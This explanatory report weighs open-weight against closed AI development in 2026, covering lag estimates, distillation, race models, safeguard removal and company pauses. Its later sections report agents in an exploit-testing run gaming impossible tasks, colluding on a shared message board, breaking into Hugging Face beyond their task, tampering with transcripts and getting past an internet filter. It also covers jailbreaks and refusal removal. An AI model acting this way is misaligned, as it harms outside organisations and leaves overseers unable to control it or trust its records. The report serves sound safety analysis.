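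Under total research transparency, anyone could pay to run experiments on the newest models, including unfinished versions, and see the results of other people's experiments. The models would stay in guarded data centres, where even the company's own researchers couldn't copy the weights. Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte a second would slow theft. However, at one byte per parameter, someone could still copy out a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro in only 32 days if nothing else used the connection. The limit therefore has to be combined with other protections, such as publishing a copy of all outgoing data.

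The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, describes how much harder it is to investigate companies today. For METR's report on the risk of losing control of AI, its staff had to explain in advance why each question was relevant. They couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Company lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the company could remove information before publication. For months only a few people at METR could discuss what they had learned. When they could talk to other experts, they heard important points they had missed.

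Total research transparency would remove most of these obstacles, but it would also give every developer the leaders' methods for building more capable systems. If each developer could advance as fast as it liked, the followers would catch up quickly and might speed up the whole field. The proposal therefore depends on the United States and China enforcing a limit on the pace of capability research. Under that limit, outsiders' contributions to safety would narrow the gap between safety and capability research.

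The AI Futures Project adds that companies would have less reason to pursue risky discoveries if competitors could copy them immediately. Its example is "neuralese", a way for AI systems to reason in numbers instead of readable text, which would make their plans harder to monitor. But companies might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them if they couldn't keep the results private.

Planned Obsolescence supports the idea but doubts it will happen soon, because the companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. METR is therefore working on a more limited system, in which outside auditors work inside the companies. Filtered transparency is closer to METR's system. It would help safety research less, because fewer people could take part, but it would give away less about capabilities. Algorithmic security would protect capability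 secrets best, but it would leave safety research with the small, isolated group that worried Kokotajlo.

### Publishing alignment methods and keeping capabilities private

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, another LessWrong post, proposes a simpler division. It predicts that governments will take over the development of the most advanced AI, and recommends that they publish the code, training procedures and tests they use for alignment while keeping their capability research secret. If the United States found a better way to detect deception in an AI system, for example, publishing it would make Chinese systems safer too. Americans would benefit, because a Chinese system that escaped control could also harm them.

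The post says this has no strategic downside, which isn't quite right because, as it also acknowledges, reinforcement learning from human feedback improves both alignment and capability. The post suggests removing the details that help capability and accepting a small loss where that's impossible. An independent authority would decide what counts as an alignment method, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to dispute its decisions.

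This proposal is designed to favour safety research more than any of the others. But safety researchers at companies already publish much of their work, so it might change little at companies. It could change much more in secret government programmes, but they are the least likely to agree to it. Outsiders also couldn't test the published methods on the strongest models, and a method that works on a small open model may fail on a large closed one.

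### Access for vetted researchers

Developers could instead give selected researchers access to the models. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, divide AI systems into three tiers. Models for learning would be weak and open to everyone. Models for research and development would be stronger, and users would have to identify themselves and accept monitoring as capability rose. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and nobody could download their weights. Public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would set the tiers, which partly addresses the worry that a developer would choose its own critics.

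Toh and Jain put most safety research in the middle tier, below the frontier. They would also let auditors and people who test models for weaknesses into the top tier. The LessWrong count suggests that the middle tier would suit most safety research, but research on controlling strong systems would need more access. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might one day share some models' weights only with verified recipients. That would allow every kind of safety research, but one careless or dishonest recipient could make the model public, as happened with LLaMA.

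Researchers can study a model's internals without having a copy of it. The NDIF project keeps open-weight models on shared computers and runs experiments that researchers send in, which can record or change the activity inside a model. A closed developer could offer a similar service for its own models, but it would have to prevent people from using the experiments to reconstruct the weights, and the service would probably reveal something about the models' design.

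Upadhyay and colleagues propose a cheaper substitute. Within three months, each developer of a frontier model would have to publish a small "analog" model with 0.5% to 5% of the original's parameters. The developer would train it on the same data and then on the larger model's outputs. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759. Academics could afford to run such a model, but its usefulness depends on the proposal's disputed claim that findings carry over to frontier models. Competitors could also learn from the published training scripts and use the analog to improve their own small models.

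Vetted access is more likely than open release to favour safety research, because those who grant it can choose projects by purpose. They could support interpretability and refuse a team that wants to build a rival product, although some safety findings would still help capability research. If a programme had more applicants than places, it could also choose among equally qualified teams by lottery. This would provide the missing comparison between similar teams with and without access, and so show how much the access helped.

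## Whether keeping models closed buys time, and how developers use it

The case for closed development depends heavily on how long closed models stay ahead and what their developers do with that time. By the end of 2026, most estimates put closed models three to eight months ahead of open-weight models.

### How long the lead is

Several groups have measured the open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one. Epoch AI has tracked it across general capabilities, and Barry measured it for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AISI published figures in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested one leading Chinese model. In the most recent study, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight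 Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Published | What was compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability, average since January 2023 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
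| July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | Frontier scores reached by Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |

Epoch AI's estimates use its Capabilities Index. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time since that date averaged four months.

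This method favors open models. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI resampled the test results many times and recalculated the scores. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, even if it was probably still weaker. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The six-month figure fits the size of the gap better. The best open models were 8 points behind on average, and at the recent rate of about 15 points a year, closed models need more than six months to gain 8 points.

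Open models may lag closed ones by even more than six months. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more to the public tests. Epoch also can't score the strongest models that closed companies haven't released.

CAISI's result depended heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but V4 Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating software between programming languages. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, though it committed to its list of tests in advance. A LessWrong post,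 *How far behind are open models*, also found that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. It adds that outside companies may run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged closed models by six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be shrinking. But AISI warned that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn", and that its result did not indicate whether open models would match the big jump that closed models had made in April 2026.

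That summer's events show why the warning was sensible. In June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued prematurely that open models had already closed the gap, so there was little point in arguing about access to Anthropic's restricted hacking model, Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 came out in July and beat the best public American models at front-end coding (programming the part of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that K3 did not take full control of the target in any of 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average.

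Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and on Anthropic's version of the same test it nearly equalled Mythos Preview, which dated from April, a lag of about four months. On Barry's broader index, the model is six to seven months behind. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw in GLM-5.3 a progression that had begun among closed models with GPT-5.2 eight months earlier. Irregular also found that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined on a test of finding planted flaws, and it had seen closed models rely on remembered code too. Such tests may therefore partly measure memory.

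A few months help defenders only if their fixes reach users in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

A second delay falls between the release of a model's weights and the day an ordinary person can run something as good at home. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. Until then, many users of the largest open models have to rent computers from a company, which could in principle notice what they are doing.

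Bostrom's argument about pausing depends on the lead over the nearest competitor of any kind, which looks much shorter. In Epoch AI's May data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2. The two-point gap between first and third is about seven weeks of progress, and it is smaller than the margins of error. The companies' unreleased models may rank differently. But on this evidence, keeping models closed gives the leading companies a lead of several months over open models and only weeks over one another.

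### Distillation and theft

Competitors can shorten a closed developer's lead through distillation, which means training their own models on the closed model's answers. This doesn't require access to the closed model's weights, and it is cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch.

In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, figures that Stout (2026) repeats in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so volume alone would not be enough to identify a fraudulent account. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team of large-scale distillation.

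The US government made a more specific allegation on 22 July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. He alleged that Moonshot had used a platform designed to evade detection, and Nvidia servers in Thailand that were subject to American export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions. Moonshot had not responded to the allegations when Business Standard reported on the dispute in August.

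The dates limit how much copying Fable 5 could explain. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. For more than two weeks between the two releases, Anthropic had to block foreign users, though Moonshot may have had other ways to access the model. If Moonshot did copy Fable 5, the copying probably affected only the last stages of K3's training, and Moonshot would already have needed a strong model of its own.

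Distillation also copies some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other things. One plausible reason is that a closed model that refuses to write attacks produces no examples of them to copy. If so, a closed developer's safeguards protect its lead in the most dangerous skills even while competitors catch up elsewhere. GLM-5.3's results a month later suggest that this protection doesn't last long, although Z.ai may have developed those skills by itself.

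Stout argues that the developer selling access is best placed to stop distillation, because it sees the accounts, the payments and the patterns of questions. He regards the alleged copying as a failure of Anthropic's security and no reason to restrict open weights. He seems right about who can act, but serving more customers gives competitors more chances to copy the model. If the developer serves only a few, it protects its lead but earns less, and fewer outsiders can check the model for faults.

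Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief would get all of the model's abilities, including those the developer had trained the model not to use. A thief could also take a model that the company had never released. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring, because both the spy agency and the company would be reluctant to disclose a theft. A theft also wouldn't show up in estimates of the open-weight lag, because a government that stole a model would have little reason to release it.

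### Why a close race is dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out what a lead is worth in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some amount of capability, which chance decides, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of

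capability − safety

The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, its payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below s − d, which gives it a payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. It will therefore cut its safety and overtake whenever e × s is greater than d. The leader can see this coming, so the most safety it can afford is

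s = d / e

up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe.

Now suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If there are n teams and capability can be anything from 0 to M, each team chooses

s = M / (n × e)

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity and M = 2, both choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. But it would also make its AI more dangerous in the cases where it was going to win anyway, and the gain doesn't cover the loss. With five teams, safety falls to 0.4.

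This is why knowing a rival's progress can increase the danger. A team that can't see its competitors gives up safety for an uncertain advantage. Once the runner-up knows it is only slightly behind, it knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to win, and the leader has to respond. For two teams with full enmity and M = 2, the average chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anything, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if everything is public. (The last two can change places when enmity is lower and capability varies less.)

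The model supports secrecy about progress, which is different from keeping weights private. Companies that publish test scores at launch reveal how far they have got, whether or not they release the weights. Secrecy about progress also conflicts with Kokotajlo's proposal that companies announce what their best internal systems can do. However, the teams in the model can't negotiate, and no outsider can stop them. If they could agree to slow down, each would need to know what the others were doing to trust the agreement.

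The model's most important assumption about closed development is that the leader uses its whole lead for safety. The modeled leader does this because, unlike a real company, it has no other use for the lead, and because it gains nothing from winning unsafely.

### An experiment with a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested part of this reasoning by analysing the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency.

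Unsafe development also paid more in every round. A player earned 2.4 units for choosing it against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. The danger came at the end, when the winner, or both players in a tie, might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of this was

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe development

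The maximum chance of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe development in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and neither came true. People in the 90% group were no more careful than those in the 60% group, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. If the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the participant's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one.

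The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). It also disappeared when the participant had just made an unsafe choice. So the experiment gives better evidence that unsafe development spreads between competitors than that falling behind causes it.

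Even the copying result came from an exploratory analysis, and because each choice followed from everything that had happened before, it doesn't prove that one move caused the next. Players always had a competitor, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without one. It is also a poor model of the AI race for two reasons. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a serious AI accident would hurt other people too. And two unsafe players earned more per round than two safe ones, so the game rewarded recklessness more than a world in which everybody loses from it would. People who run AI companies also have advisers, regulators and reputations to consider, and they compete for much longer than a few rounds.

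### Anthropic's condition for pausing

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

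This is close to Bostrom's reasoning about who is in a position to pause. But the change lets Anthropic carry on in a close race, where Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman expect the least safety. If Epoch AI's scores are a fair guide, the leading companies have been in such a race for most of 2026. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to conclude that its lead isn't significant enough.

### The pauses of 2026

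OpenAI and Anthropic still stopped some of their work that summer. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had also suspended internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its new, stricter controls, after concluding that the model might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

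Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, the day before it released Claude Fable 5.1, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second stop was broader. By 25 September, the company had said it was pausing other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. Press Trust of India attributed the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press linked the decision to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no length for the pause and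 said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

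The three pauses were responses to incidents, whereas Bostrom had in mind a company deciding beforehand that it was far enough ahead to stop and finish its safety work. Shelving GPT-6.1 comes closest, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model. But withholding a model from customers doesn't stop a company from using it internally or from training its successor.

The pauses with known lengths were also short. Two weeks is a small fraction of Bostrom's six months and about a seventh of the 93 days that Raschka estimates Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind the frontier, so the pauses are weak evidence about whether a company would give up most of its lead for safety. They do suggest that a brief stop sets a company back less than companies in a race may fear, since OpenAI still launched one of the world's strongest models in September. It helped that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's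 closest competitors, had slowed some of its own work around the same time.

Most of these decisions did not depend on keeping weights private. Moonshot or Z.ai could also stop a training run or refuse to publish a model that had failed a test, and Z.ai did hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. A developer can accept such a delay more easily when keeping its weights private preserves its lead.

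## What has gone wrong with open and with closed models

The pauses of 2026 followed accidents at companies that keep their weights private. In the same months, outside testers found that the strongest open-weight models would help with hacking tasks that some closed models refused. Open models have mainly made misuse easier, while the most serious known accidents have happened at companies with closed models.

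### What GLM-5.2 would help with

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

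CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that clearly stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers added well-known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step. The difference is probably due to how the requests were worded, since a task that mentions no victim looks much like a security engineer's ordinary work. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

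So GLM-5.2 did have safeguards, and SaferAI's finding applies only to the tasks it tested. The two groups agree that the model would build attacks if the user didn't state a bad intention, which is the result that matters most to a would-be attacker. AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open models.

In June, a criminal could choose between the best closed models, which often refused, and GLM-5.2, which seldom refused but was a weaker hacker. On a CAISI test of attacks on browser software, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI ran the closed models without their outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure what they could do. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 came close to older closed models on short, well-defined tasks but solved none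 of the challenges in a suite of long, multi-step attacks.

In August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly equalled Mythos Preview on Anthropic's hacking test. In Anthropic's account of its research, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking ability available to malicious people, but that defenders can benefit from it too.

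Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* treats the report with some suspicion because Anthropic sells a closed competitor and is considering a stock market listing. It notes that the version Z.ai released refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do. The refusal rate fell to 6% only after Anthropic's researchers altered the model to remove its refusals. Tom's Hardware finds this unsurprising because altered copies of open models are common. It adds that running one at a useful speed would take an enormous amount of computing power.

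The cost is less of an obstacle than it sounds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it could fit in the memory of three H200 chips. A home computer can't hold a model that large, but a small rented server can. Tom's Hardware itself reports that the lighter version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built a working chain of attacks on known flaws for $20.40.

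The refusal rates are more informative. If a released model refuses as often as Claude but an altered copy refuses 6% of the time, the released model's rate tells us very little about the risk of publishing the weights. CAISI makes the same point about its own tests, which measured only what people could get by asking, and treats the results for GLM-5.2 as a minimum.

### How durable safeguards are

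*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), a survey with contributors from universities, AISI and Hugging Face, found that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. It also cites versions trained for malicious tasks. Transformer notes that Hugging Face hosts many of the "uncensored" copies. Many people want an uncensored model for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction or testing their own network, so the number of copies doesn't measure how many people use them for crime.

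Removing refusals becomes more dangerous as models grow. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. Removing the safeguards exposed more dangerous ability in biology, chemistry and hacking, and the increase was greater in larger models. A small model has little dangerous knowledge, so its refusals matter less. These models are old, but there is no obvious reason for the pattern to have reversed.

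Developers could avoid the problem by filtering the dangerous material out of a model's training data. The best evidence that this can work is the Deep Ignorance experiment, in which models trained on filtered data resisted a good deal of retraining on biology. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Other attempts have gone less well, and one group found that its version of filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss.

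Filtering training data seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering, and it works poorly for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests. Hacking is an awkward case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. For example, Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this weakened the model only modestly.

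A second approach is to train a model so that later tampering fails. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make tampering expensive. That would stop casual misuse, but if one person pays to remove the safeguards and uploads the result, anyone can download it. Tamper resistance would therefore be useful against organised criminals only if overcoming it were too expensive for anyone willing to share the result.

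In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Casper was fairly hopeful. He said that methods exist to meaningfully reduce the risks of open weights, and that people who work on AI safety needed to take doing so more seriously. His survey lists 16 unsolved technical problems, which suggests that much work remains.

Some companies sell or give away protections that run outside the model. The Next Web describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight program from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against written rules. A hospital that runs an open model for its patients could make it safer by adding such a filter, but a criminal running an open model would leave the filter out.

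### Harm traced to open weights

The clearest harm that investigators have traced to open weights is synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. Altered versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making these images, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite, some of it by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for such images online. The harm is serious and continuing. Keeping the weights private would have helped, because a company running the image generator could have blocked the requests and reported the users.

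Much less is known about what has gone wrong with open text models. Nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack to one, and the known malicious versions are better evidence that people want such tools than of how they have used them. Open text models may have caused little serious harm so far, or nobody may have connected the harm to them.

Many small cases probably go unrecorded. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone has more than 3 million downloads a month, and OpenAI can't see what happens to any of them. Investigators can often recognise a generator's work in an abusive image, but a phishing email or a piece of malicious code usually carries no sign of which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. Casper and colleagues count this lack of information among the basic difficulties of managing open weights, since researchers can't weigh harms against benefits without knowing how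 people use the models.

A lack of monitoring explains the absence of small cases better than the absence of large ones, because people would notice a disaster even without monitoring. If a hospital's computers stop working, the staff and the police will know, even if nobody can say which model the attackers used. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the company worked out that an agent was responsible days before anyone knew whose it was.

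The lack of a known catastrophe is evidence that open models had not caused one by late 2026, but it is weak evidence about the future. GLM-5.3 had been public for only a few months by then, and earlier open models were worse at hacking. Biological attacks are so rare that even Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year is compatible with many years in a row without an attack.

### Misuse that closed developers caught

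Closed developers can point to people they have stopped. OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted state-backed hackers, and Anthropic banned Claude users over possible biological weapons work.

These successes are real, but their size is uncertain. A company knows how many accounts it has banned but not how many misusers it has missed, and it chooses which cases to publish. It also loses sight of people once it bans them. Someone Anthropic banned in the summer of 2026 could have switched to GLM-5.2, and the ban's effect would then depend on how much worse that model was at the particular task. The state-backed hackers had worse substitutes because open models at the time were further behind closed ones.

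Safeguards on closed models fail too, and at some companies they fail often. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, tricks that work on many different harmful requests, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude withstood the techniques that defeated GLM-5.3, but Anthropic chose the techniques and ran the test. For a criminal, which company made a closed model may therefore matter as much as whether a model is closed or open.

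A closed developer keeps the chance to correct a failure after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have withdrawn a faulty version of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The worst known accident at a closed developer began as a safety test. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started experiments with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. It reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test and launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, intending each agent to work in isolation. According to OpenAI, the main cause of the accident was an internal-only research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

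Some of the tasks were impossible because ExploitGym's developers had unknowingly included flaws that nobody could exploit in the required way. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and in the process some discovered that other agents were running alongside them. That evening one agent set up a message board on a shared system, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours.

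Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents eventually used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many worked together to find a cheat that would help all of them. One agent handed out hundreds of jobs, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

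By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 of them. OpenAI says the agents also gained access to other outside systems.

Hundreds of agents taking a test broke into a real company's computers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the passing answer, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Early accounts had suggested that the agents were after the test answers, and Fortune (2026) described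 them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for those answers.

Nobody had told the agents to carry out the attack, and their reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside their task before they joined it. This was therefore a loss of control in the ordinary sense, even though the agents had no grand aim. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. His description is mildly reassuring about these agents but less so about testing, because a mundane goal and a broken task were enough to produce the attack.

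Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, reported it to the police and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack had wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended, and the investigators don't know why so many ended at once. OpenAI had complete control over the models, but it had to notice what they were doing before it could stop them.

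OpenAI had warnings before the incident. Its technical account reports that agents had used the same shared system to communicate with each other in May. In early July, agents compromised that system and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the signs, so no outsider could have acted on them.

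### How much the investigators could see

The inquiry into the attack is the most detailed public look at an accident inside a closed developer, and it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received the messages from the main board and about 1,300 full transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI offered the second and third visits, and more data, after they pointed out gaps in the material they had received.

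The agreement also excluded OpenAI's response to the attack, and incidents from earlier in training, from the inquiry. OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public, although the investigators say the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but the inquiry used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by what they wrote.

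There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for anyone to read in the time available, so the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had tampered with parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The changes were small, but they weaken a common argument for closed development, which is that a company can always look back at its records. If agents can alter those records, the company also has to protect the records from the agents.

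The Decoder reports that METR now wants companies to keep a list of such incidents and investigate the root causes of the worst ones, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Open weights would let outsiders run the models but not analyse the training data. Neither kind of access would give them the company's logs, which held most of the evidence in this case.

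### The open model in Hugging Face's defence

After closed models blocked its analysis, Hugging Face turned to the open model GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face needed a model that would comply with such requests, which is the same behavior that worried SaferAI.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands money, can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. He thinks developers shouldn't publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

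Papadatos is probably right about the hospital, and Delangue is right that Hugging Face needed help immediately. A closed company that gives vetted defenders access could have met the same need if it had already approved Hugging Face. The case is a strong argument against crude refusals but a weaker one for publishing the weights of every strong model, because how one well-staffed technology company coped with an attack is a poor guide to how organisations with nobody to run the model would fare.

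### Accidents at other developers

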